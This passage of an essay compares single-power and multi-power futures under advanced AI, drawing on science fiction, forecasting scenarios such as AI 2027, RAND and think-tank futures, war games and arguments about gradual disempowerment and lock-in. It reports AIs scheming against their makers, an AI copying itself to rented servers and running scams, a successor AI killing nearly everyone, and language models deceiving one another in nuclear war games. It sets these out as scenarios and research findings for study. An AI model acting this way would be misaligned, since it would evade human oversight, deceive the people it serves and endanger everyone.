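c + r × D < q × D, or equivalently q > r + c / D.

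If D is 1,000, c is 1 and nobody can trace the attack, attacking is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.1 per cent. No message from a stranger could bring q that low. If the attack has a 20 per cent chance of giving the attacker away, q has to be above 20.1 per cent. If peaceful contact were worth 100, even an untraceable attack would be worthwhile only when q was above 10.1 per cent.

Distance strengthens Luo's case. An observer 50 light years away sees its neighbour as it was 50 years ago, and a weapon travelling at the speed of light takes another 50 years to arrive. By the time the weapon hits, the neighbour has had a century to develop beyond what the observer saw. By then it might have settled other planets, and destroying its home would leave survivors with a reason to retaliate. Luo's second assumption makes this more likely, because a civilisation that keeps expanding becomes harder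 to hide and to destroy.

States on one planet only partly meet these conditions. A message can cross the Earth in about a tenth of a second. Governments trade with one another, have embassies and spies, and keep long records of one another's behaviour. They can hide a project, but they all know which other countries exist. An attacker would have trouble staying anonymous after a bombing, and a nuclear-armed victim could hit back, so r is high.

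Other conditions are closer to being met. Very fast AI progress would resemble the technological explosion, because a government could no longer feel safe from a rival that was a year behind. Easy communication doesn't make promises believable, as the commitment problem shows. In Liu's novel, several human warships flee a lost battle together. Their crews can talk to one another without long delays, but they kill one another because there aren't enough supplies for all of them.

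The argument fits a secret AI project better than it fits a state, because under MAIM a developer that announced a breakthrough would invite sabotage. It would fit an AI that had escaped human control even better, since people might not know the AI existed, and those who found it would probably try to destroy it.

Luo uses this danger as a deterrent. He first tests his theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which somebody later destroys. Meanwhile, a single Trisolaran probe defeats Earth's entire space fleet. Luo then threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, although this would also reveal Earth's. The Trisolarans divert their fleet and agree to help human science.

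Ordinary nuclear deterrence requires a country to have its own weapons, but Luo's threat relies on a third party to do the damage, so a very weak power can deter a strong one. Similarly, a small country that discovered a secret bid for dominance through AI could threaten to tell the other great powers. The threat could fail if the leader silenced the country first or the other powers didn't believe the accusation, and the country would lose its leverage once it had told them.

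Whether the threat works also depends on who makes it. In the sequel, *Death's End*, Luo hands control of the broadcast to a successor whom the Trisolarans consider unlikely to use it, and they attack within minutes.

### Fictional evidence

None of these plots is evidence that anything like it will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls the mistake of treating them as evidence "generalization from fictional evidence". LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains that people don't believe the *Terminator* films are true but still treat them like a case from history. They respond to a proposal to build a very intelligent AI as if an earlier one had led to nuclear war.

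Somebody once cited a character from the sequel to *The Peace War*, who has a computer connected to his brain, as a sign that Vinge didn't expect such devices to increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. The way Vinge wrote the character may be slight evidence of what he expected, but he may have had other reasons for it.

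Stories mislead partly because an author has to settle every detail, such as which weapon the hero carries, while a forecaster can give several outcomes different probabilities or admit to not knowing. The plot of *Colossus* requires two governments to build such machines, give them irrevocable control and link them together. The machines must also have compatible goals, outwit their makers and survive every attempt to disarm them. If each of these six steps had an even chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the whole plot would have a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

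Yudkowsky thinks the greater harm comes from starting with a story at all. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures and each bit of evidence halves the number, it takes 98 bits to reduce them to four. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is considering one future that a screenwriter chose, without the evidence needed to single it out. The film also suggests a war between humans and robots, so people discuss who would win and neglect other questions, such as how many kinds of mind an AI could have.

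Fiction's choice of plots is also biased. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. He thought this might be much more probable than a human victory over invading robots, but less fun to watch. According to LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias*, he used the term "good-story bias" for the error of preferring predictions that make good stories.

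The same bias affects stories about dominance. If a leader disabled all its rivals in an afternoon, there would be little left to tell, which may be why Vinge sets his quick war half a century in the past and starts when the losers have a chance again. In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan goes online at the end of the third season, and the heroes have to survive two more seasons for the series to continue. Such works are poor evidence of how often the weaker side recovers, because they include only contests long enough to fill a book or a series.

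Even an experiment inside a story proves nothing about the real world. Luo becomes more convinced of his theory when the star is destroyed, but Liu decided what would happen to the star. Gibson wrote in 2004 that *Neuromancer* owed much of its long life to his "almost perfect ignorance" of the technology.

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig think fiction can nevertheless inform public decisions. In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2021), they complain that policymakers dismiss some stories as mere entertainment and get carried away by others. In *Storylistening* (2022), they propose a more careful use of stories, which they call "storylistening", and identify four things stories can do: frame the system under debate, inform a group's sense of itself, serve as models of the world and help people anticipate the future. *Public Criticism* (Dillon, 2022) describes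 the third function, modelling, as reasoning about a real system through a substitute. In *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence*, Dillon, Craig and Tasker distinguish storylistening from telling stories to persuade.

This defence is compatible with most of Yudkowsky's warning. A model can show that something is possible under certain assumptions without showing that the assumptions are true, and Dillon and Craig want stories to be one kind of evidence among several. They disagree with him more about where to begin. Yudkowsky worries that remembered stories "rush in and do your thinking for you". Comparing several stories reduces that risk, because their authors disagree. Jones has his two machines merge, while the two AIs in *Person of Interest* have incompatible ideas about human freedom and fight each other. But a reader who knows only stories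 about conflict may still overlook a future in which power shifts gradually, without a fight.

Fiction is most useful for suggesting motives and moves that a planner would otherwise miss. The planner can then set aside the characters and gadgets and look for real evidence about those motives and moves. *The Peace War* suggests asking whether a rival could reach the same capability with far fewer resources, and DeepSeek's cheap model gives some reason to think so. *Neuromancer* suggests checking whether an AI can recruit people who don't know whom they are working for, which researchers could test in a controlled experiment. The planner has to get probabilities from other sources, including scenarios written as forecasts.

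## Forecasting scenarios and war games

A forecasting scenario describes one possible future in detail, with dates, characters and a plot. It can read like a novel, but its writers try to choose the events that seem most likely to happen next, rather than those that make a good story. A scenario gives less information than a forecast with probabilities, because readers see only one path and don't learn how likely the writers thought it was.

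Even a scenario's date can mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 53 per cent over later years, with a smaller chance in each. A scenario set in the most likely year would take place in 2027, although the forecaster thinks AI will more likely than not arrive in 2030 or later.

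### One race with two endings

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends. After that, it depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

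A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and its American competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent, which is about six months behind and short of chips. Chinese spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must either steal the current model or wait for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal.

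They wait until February 2027, then steal a model called Agent-2. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but this lag matters more than the earlier six-month one. OpenBrain's AI now makes its research on algorithms 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, up from 10 times in June, so two months of this work equal between 20 and 50 months of research without AI. In early 2026, when AI made the research only 1.5 times as fast, a six-month lag equaled nine months. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain, who had passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

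The American public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when someone leaks a memo warning that it may be working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using it. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is close behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 gradually wins the trust of American officials. China's leader fears that the United States could overthrow his government and offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. The president refuses because he thinks he is winning. Each country's AI then convinces its own side that the other is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build up enormous arsenals.

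The two AIs have different goals, but neither wants to fight. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both and supposedly serve everyone. The replacement happens in stages, so a side that broke the deal when it was 30 per cent complete would have to fight the converted 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Once most of the chips run the new AI, it can also search for hidden data centres. This would make it harder for either AI to keep a secret copy of itself, and the possibility of such copies is one of the obstacles to merging goals.

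Consensus-1 actually serves the goals of the two old AIs. The governments believe they have made peace between two powers, but only one is left. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the US government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They go back to a type of AI that reasons in readable text, which lets them catch signs of misalignment. Eventually they build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and the Americans give it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The committee uses its power fairly well, but nobody outside it could have forced it to do so.

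Both endings are unipolar, with an AI ruling in one and a handful of people in the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then looked for a more hopeful outcome from the same situation. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

Several assumptions in "AI 2027" favour a single winner. OpenBrain keeps its lead throughout, whereas real AI developers rarely stay ahead for long. The step from an AI that outperforms the best programmers to superintelligence takes nine months, so DeepCent's three-month lag late in the race is a third of that period. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower. At that slowest pace, the step would take 45 months and the same lag would be a fifteenth of it. China also never attacks, although it expects a sudden and lasting loss of power. Under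 the bargaining model of war, that is when a state has the most reason to attack.

AI 2027's authors have since changed some of their forecasts. In July 2025 they reported that, after updates to their model, their median date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was a year and a half later. That November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their medians had been somewhat later. The scenario also has China starting to merge its AI research in mid-2026, and there is little sign that this happened.

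In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depicts what they think should happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment and spreading power widely. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with him, Kokotajlo doesn't expect the problems to be solved in time. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this would slow China too, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress.

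### What leads to one power or several

Comparing scenarios that start from different assumptions can show which assumptions matter. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. The centre says its scenarios are plausible but not predictive.

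In "The Plateau", developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and small, cheap models spread. In one ending, AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool. In the other, the leading company makes a breakthrough, but competitors hire away its researchers. Four months later, another company has a similar model that anyone can download. Hackers remove its safeguards, governments can't recall it, and many people are worse off, but nobody comes close to dominating.

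"Big AI" assumes that progress depends on computing power, which is too expensive for newcomers. Three American companies end up with about 85 per cent of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its rules on training data, the companies threaten to withdraw their services, and the EU backs down. They use the same threat against American states. Although the companies have no armies, so many businesses and public agencies depend on them that governments stop passing laws the companies dislike.

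This is more believable for Europe than for the United States, where Anthropic quickly obeyed the government's order in June 2026. A government with power over a company's staff and buildings can more easily dare the company to carry out a threat than a government that only buys its services.

In "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. The incident frightens governments into funding safety research together. The United States and China also agree to keep their companies from releasing more capable models, but they refuse to stop developing AI internally, so the public can no longer see how far ahead the leaders are.

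The outcome depends largely on a technical discovery. In one ending, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception by an AI, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that lets a few licensed companies build advanced systems under inspection. In the other, developers switch to AI whose reasoning people can't read, alignment research falls behind, and trust between the two countries breaks down. Both endings start from the same political situation, so they illustrate how much a treaty may depend on its members having something they can check.

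The other two scenarios deal with geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff by self-improving AI.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight imagined futures, sorted by who benefits. The researchers chose futures that would have large effects, including some they considered unlikely, and revised them after interviewing 26 people, mostly AI experts. Several actors race closely to build AGI in the first four futures, while one actor leads in the last four.

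| Scenario | Main assumptions | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Defence keeps up with attack, and allies restrict the supply of chips | The United States and its allies lead, but rivals remain |
| Cold War 2 | AGI is expensive, but China can get what it needs to build it | The United States and China, roughly equal |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads widely | Many states, companies and groups |
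| The Corked Bottle | An early accident leads to a treaty with weak inspections | The United States and China, both cheating |
| The New '90s | AI favours attack, and the United States needs little foreign help to build it | The United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits centralised governments, and China adopts it faster | China |
| The AGI Coup | One project leads, but governments lose power to its AGI | The AGI |
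| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One project leads, and a war stops it | Nobody gains AGI |

"Cold War 2" and "The Wild Frontier" differ in the price of AGI. In the first, only a large state or company can afford to build it, so there are two main powers, while in the second it is cheap and there are many. In the two futures where the United States does best, the American government's approach depends on the balance between offence and defence. It lets its allies and companies spread the technology if defence keeps up, but takes direct control if AI finds security flaws much faster than anyone can fix them.

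The scenarios are weaker evidence about which outcome is more likely. Pavel and colleagues start by assuming that either one actor or several will lead development, and the first assumption naturally tends to produce one dominant power. They acknowledge that political power also shapes development, since a government can concentrate development through export controls. They are also unsure whether being first matters, because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits.

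"The New '90s" might not be unipolar in the sense that matters here. America's rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it, but nothing in the scenario neutralises their nuclear weapons.

Expert interviews can also leave blind spots. For RAND's earlier set of scenarios, Pavel and colleagues consulted experts in 2023, who agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. One of the scenarios nevertheless imagined China doing so. DeepSeek's R1 appeared fourteen months later. It didn't put China ahead, but it would have surprised American officials less if they had taken that scenario seriously.

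### Games with human players

The writer of a scenario decides what every side does. In a war game, different people make those decisions, and they may do things the designers didn't expect.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams play as governments and AI companies, invest in research and negotiate with one another, and facilitators decide the outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played over four years. Races between teams tended to make the imagined world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, and cybersecurity strongly influenced who stayed ahead. Unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game.

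These results fit the arguments about commitment and theft, but they come from the facilitators' experience of the games, and facilitators may remember the most dramatic sessions best. The rules also determine much of what players do. If the rules let research eventually give one team an unbeatable weapon, sensible players will race for it, whether or not such a weapon could exist. The same is true of the 25 exercises behind *AI 2027*. They may have revealed overlooked moves, but they can't independently confirm the scenario if they started from similar assumptions about how fast AI would improve.

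RAND's Day After AGI exercises concentrate on a single decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of these exercises that used a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that also signals a larger change caused by AI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion as they work out what the crisis means. This format helps show what information officials would want and where they would disagree. It is less useful for predicting a rival's response, because the players approach the crisis from the American side.

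Players in such games know that nobody will die if they start a war and that the game will end in a few hours or days, so they may take risks that a president would avoid. They also often work on AI or security already, and may know the standard arguments about races beforehand. A designer could test how much the rules matter by running the same crisis under different ones, for example by making a stolen model useful in half the games and nearly useless in the rest. If players hid their research and broke agreements in both versions, the result would be more convincing.

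### Games between language models

Researchers can run many more games if language models play all the sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced its intentions and then chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intentions.

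The models played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited war, in about 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or made a real concession, even when it was losing badly. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to give way, which would weaken the case for MAIM if governments behaved the same way.

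The models also deceived one another without being told to. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which made it look trustworthy, but later went further than it had said. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A leader who sees a rival about to achieve a decisive advantage also faces a kind of deadline, so the effect is worth testing in games about AI races.

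The main reason to doubt the 95 per cent figure is the design of the simulation. Payne gave the models a crisis and a long list of violent options, and his simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen. No citizens, generals or allies could refuse to go along. Newer models have also replaced the three Payne tested, and they may behave differently. Chance is a smaller source of uncertainty. If the 21 games had been independent, the range consistent with 20 nuclear games out of 21 would be about 76 to almost 100 per cent.

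Earlier experiments had found that models escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, each time having copies of one model run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment shows how fiction can get into a war game. One model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions, once explained its move by reproducing the opening text of *Star Wars*.

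Newer models are less likely to make such an obvious mistake, but they have been trained on novels about nuclear war, histories of the Cuban missile crisis and Cold War theories of deterrence. A model given a similar crisis may continue it the way such stories usually go. Fiction about the outbreak of nuclear war is much more common than fiction about a crisis that officials quietly settle, so the training data could bias models towards escalation.

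The best way to check whether language models play war games as people do is to give both the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) did this with 214 national security experts and a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed considerably when the scenario did. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Their decisions hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

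## Is one power or several safer for everyone else?

Scenarios and war games focus on the people who make the decisions. Nearly everyone else would have no part in those decisions but would have to live with the result. Whether they would be safer under one power or several depends partly on the AI systems themselves and partly on what people can do to one another with advanced technology.

### How many aligned AIs are enough?

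Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powers. In their thought experiment, each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If ten AIs are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If a flaw in one means the same flaw in all ten, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the chance at about 38 per cent.

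One aligned AI among ten may not be able to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, but they don't say how many that is. The number depends largely on how easy it is to attack compared with defend. If defence is easy, one aligned AI might be enough to protect some people. If the AIs form coalitions and the majority wins, at least six must be aligned. If attack is so easy that any one AI could release a disease that kills everyone, all ten must be aligned. The table gives the chance of having enough aligned AIs if their flaws are independent.

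| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Ten AIs, one is enough | Ten AIs, three needed | Ten AIs, six needed | Ten AIs, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 11% |

When alignment is hard, ten AIs are safer than one only if one or two aligned AIs are enough to protect everybody. When alignment is fairly easy, ten are safer even if protecting people takes an aligned majority, but far more dangerous if a single misaligned AI could kill everyone. If the AIs' flaws are perfectly correlated, every figure in a row equals the first, and having ten AIs brings no benefit from variety to weigh against the risk that they fight.

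The risk of war between AIs could outweigh the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people might be a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer. Suppose ten AIs give humanity a 65 per cent chance of surviving at first, but every later year brings a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. The chance of survival falls below 10 per cent after about 93 years. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the same fall takes almost 1,900 years.

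### Second chances, variety and refuge

Developers have learned to align today's models largely by trial and error. If a single AI takes control of the world and turns out to be flawed, they may not get a second attempt. If there are several AIs, people can compare them, learn from the failures and build better ones, as long as no flawed AI does irreversible damage first.

When there are several powers, one can also try a policy that another has rejected. In the 1430s the Chinese court ended its great ocean voyages, and nobody else in China could continue them. When the king of Portugal turned Christopher Columbus down half a century later, Columbus could ask Spain.

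People have also been confident in moral views that were wrong. In 1700, slavery was legal in most of the world, and a permanent world government founded that year might have kept it. Suppose each power has a 20 per cent chance of having good values. With one power, there is a 20 per cent chance that all the world's resources serve good ends. With five independent powers of equal size, the expected share of resources serving good ends is still 20 per cent, but the chance that at least one power has good values rises to 67 per cent. Having several powers is better if the good ones can persuade the others or trade with them.

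Variety also makes it more likely that some power has terrible values. If each of five powers independently has a 10 per cent chance of torturing its dissidents, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. Such a power would have fewer victims than a world government that did the same, and some victims might escape abroad, as some East Germans did.

But refugees need a country that will let them in. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and almost all of the countries declined to admit many more.

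### Dangerous technology in many hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. Governments couldn't keep these materials away from most people, as they do with plutonium. The secret would eventually get out, and extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

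Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in at least one of three respects.

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns.
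- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

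If destruction is easy, even very effective policing may not prevent it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss at least eight.

To stop them all, states might have to watch everyone. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers check anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. Several powers could each run such a system, but a country that refused, perhaps because it valued privacy, would leave the others exposed.

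Surveillance at home does little about weapons that states themselves are tempted to use. If a new technology made a first strike safe, two rivals might each attack for fear that the other would strike first. Bostrom thinks only effective global governance would reliably prevent this, and he lists AI among the technologies that could make a first strike safe.

Bostrom says outright that he offers no overall judgement on mass surveillance, though readers often take him to be recommending it. He also says that he mostly leaves the dangers of such powers aside. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter says that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in narrow conditions, such as when one person could kill billions with a biological weapon. He also describes much milder measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that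 nobody else needs a machine for making it.

The hardest question is when to build a surveillance system, because building one takes years and the warning might come only days before the first attack. But a system built in advance is available to any tyrant who later comes to power, even if no catastrophic technology is ever invented. The case for building it early therefore assumes that catastrophe from a new technology is more likely than tyranny, or would be worse. It also assumes that defences such as vaccines and air filters can't keep up.

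### Competition that wears values away

Even a peaceful world of several powers might slowly lose what people care about. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and compete for resources. They might hand more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until the economy was thriving but nobody in it was conscious. Or they might stay conscious but give up play, humour, art and love because minds that did nothing but work had an advantage.

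A group that grows slightly faster than its rivals will eventually hold most of the resources if its advantage lasts. Suppose one group spends part of its income on art and helping others, and its resources grow by 9 per cent a year. A rival that spends everything on expansion grows by 10 per cent. If the rival starts with 1 per cent of all resources, it will have half of them after about 500 years.

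The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such expanders "locusts". In his 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, he looks for the hardest version of the problem, in which good values are inherently at a disadvantage. The problem remains even if researchers learn to align AI, because people who build aligned AI can still lose to people, or AIs, who care only about growth.

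However, a group with good values could put everything into expansion now and enjoy the results later. That works for those who care about the distant future, but not for people who need help this year. Slower growth also matters less if nobody can take what the slow growers already own. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk considered the problem real but moderate, guessing that leaving the locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter added that serious countermeasures would be necessary if attack were easy in space.

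*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) gives a different reply, arguing that human values are not arbitrary because they evolved under the same harsh competition as the rest of life. Competition among AIs might therefore also favour some values that people would recognise. But human affection evolved in animals that raise helpless children and need one another's help, and AIs that can copy themselves may not have to raise young or rely on one another. Competition could also favour the worse human traits, since evolution gave people cruelty and a taste for revenge.

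Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses whether the rise of agriculture is an early example of a future that nobody chose. Farming supported far more people on the same land, so farmers displaced foragers across most of the world, although skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than foragers. Foragers did not choose this outcome, and a band that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming. The example is also some reason not to despair, because farming eventually made possible nearly everything people now value about civilisation.

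### Losing control without a takeover

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a faster version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies let AI systems take over management because automated companies work faster, and those that keep human managers lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. They become too complicated for regulators to understand and too important to shut down, and eventually use up resources people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Replacing any single company would not change the outcome, because another would take over its role.

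Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that aligning individual AI systems was still the easiest way to make progress on this problem. An AI that truly served its owner would warn about the loss of oxygen long before it became dangerous, and could help owners agree on a limit. This reply answers the part of Critch's story in which nobody understands what is happening, but it helps less if every owner understands the danger and would go bankrupt by stopping alone.

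Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Replacing people with AI removes a reason for economies and cultures, not only governments, to serve them, and these losses reinforce one another. For example, a company with no human workers can spend its profits on changing public opinion, which makes the company harder to regulate. This can happen without an AI-enabled coup or an AI that wants power.

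People could still own the companies and vote. If AI made the economy ten times as large and people's share of income fell to 20 per cent, their income would still double. But it would depend on property laws, and they would have little to bargain with if somebody powerful wanted to change those laws. Aligned AI advisers could help voters notice the danger in time, if voters still had enough influence to act on the advice.

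Competition makes gradual disempowerment harder to stop, because a country that keeps people in important jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. A single ruler would not necessarily be better, because a world government that no longer needed workers would have just as little reason to look after them and no competitor to fear. The danger of competition is therefore a better argument for shared limits on competition than for putting one power in charge.

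### What a single power could fix

A single power could impose such limits without negotiating. It could forbid dangerous weapons and inspect any building. At the height of the Cold War, the world had 70,000 nuclear warheads. According to Bostrom, getting rid of most of them would have greatly reduced the risk of annihilation and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

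A power without rivals would also have no reason to rush its AI research. That benefit may come too late, because if the power won its position by hurrying to build a superintelligence, it would already have taken the most dangerous step. It could test later systems patiently, but only if the first one did not prevent this. The benefit is much greater if a common authority is in place before anybody builds a superintelligence.

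In his 2004 essay, Bostrom also sees a singleton as the way to control the erosion of values. It could, for example, tax work that serves only competition or subsidise activities that make life worth living. No outsider could gain an advantage by ignoring its rules.

A single power can have the authority to solve a problem without knowing how. Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977, which gave it authority over most of Newfoundland's cod. The cod still collapsed, partly because government scientists had overestimated how many fish were left, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. A single government also doesn't guarantee peace. The Taiping Rebellion, fought within the Chinese empire from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people. A true singleton could suppress a rebellion like that, whether it ruled well or tyrannically.

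### When a mistake becomes permanent

Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

Until now tyrannies have ended or softened. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that this often happened after a leader died, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao. Citizens and officials could also see that people in freer countries lived better. A world government would remove that comparison, and longer lives for rulers or better ways of screening officials for loyalty could solve the problem of succession. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He therefore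 argued that anyone proposing world government as a solution to other disasters should count this risk against it.

AI could remove more of the usual causes of change. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether this could lead to lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes practically impossible to reverse. A government could store its goals on computers in many places and correct any copying errors. AI systems could apply those goals to new situations and, when unsure, consult a preserved copy of an earlier system. The systems would not age, and the government could check them for disloyalty. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

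They argue that a permanent human tyranny is possible but don't claim that it is likely. It also requires aligned AI, because a ruler whose systems drift away from their instructions can't lock anything in. Progress in alignment therefore reduces the risk of an AI takeover but makes such a tyranny easier.

Suppose a decent world government has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny. If tyranny is permanent, the chance of one arising within a thousand years is about 63 per cent. If instead a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a decent government, the world spends only about 5 per cent of its time under tyranny in the long run. Whether the same risk of tyranny is tolerable or disastrous can therefore depend on whether a tyranny can end.

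Several powers can produce lock-in too. Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that rulers might use AI to enforce a permanent deal that protected each of them at home. A lasting arrangement needn't be bad, since few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery. The danger is in fixing too many things at once, before anyone has had time to discover the mistakes.

### Between one power and many

One compromise is a common authority that deals only with a few extreme dangers, which is all the vulnerable world argument supports. Bostrom wants the ability to prevent wars between great powers, regulate the most dangerous technologies and settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. States could disagree about everything else. The argument is about safety rather than fairness, so, as Bostrom notes, one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy it just as well.

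An authority over AI would have to be stronger than any state that broke the rules, and whoever controlled it might then use it for other purposes. The United Nations Security Council avoids this by giving five powers a veto, but that means it can't restrain any of them. The founders of an AI authority could similarly make misuse harder by letting it inspect and shut down computers but not have an army, and by keeping the computers in several countries. States would then have to enforce its decisions together, which they might fail to do.

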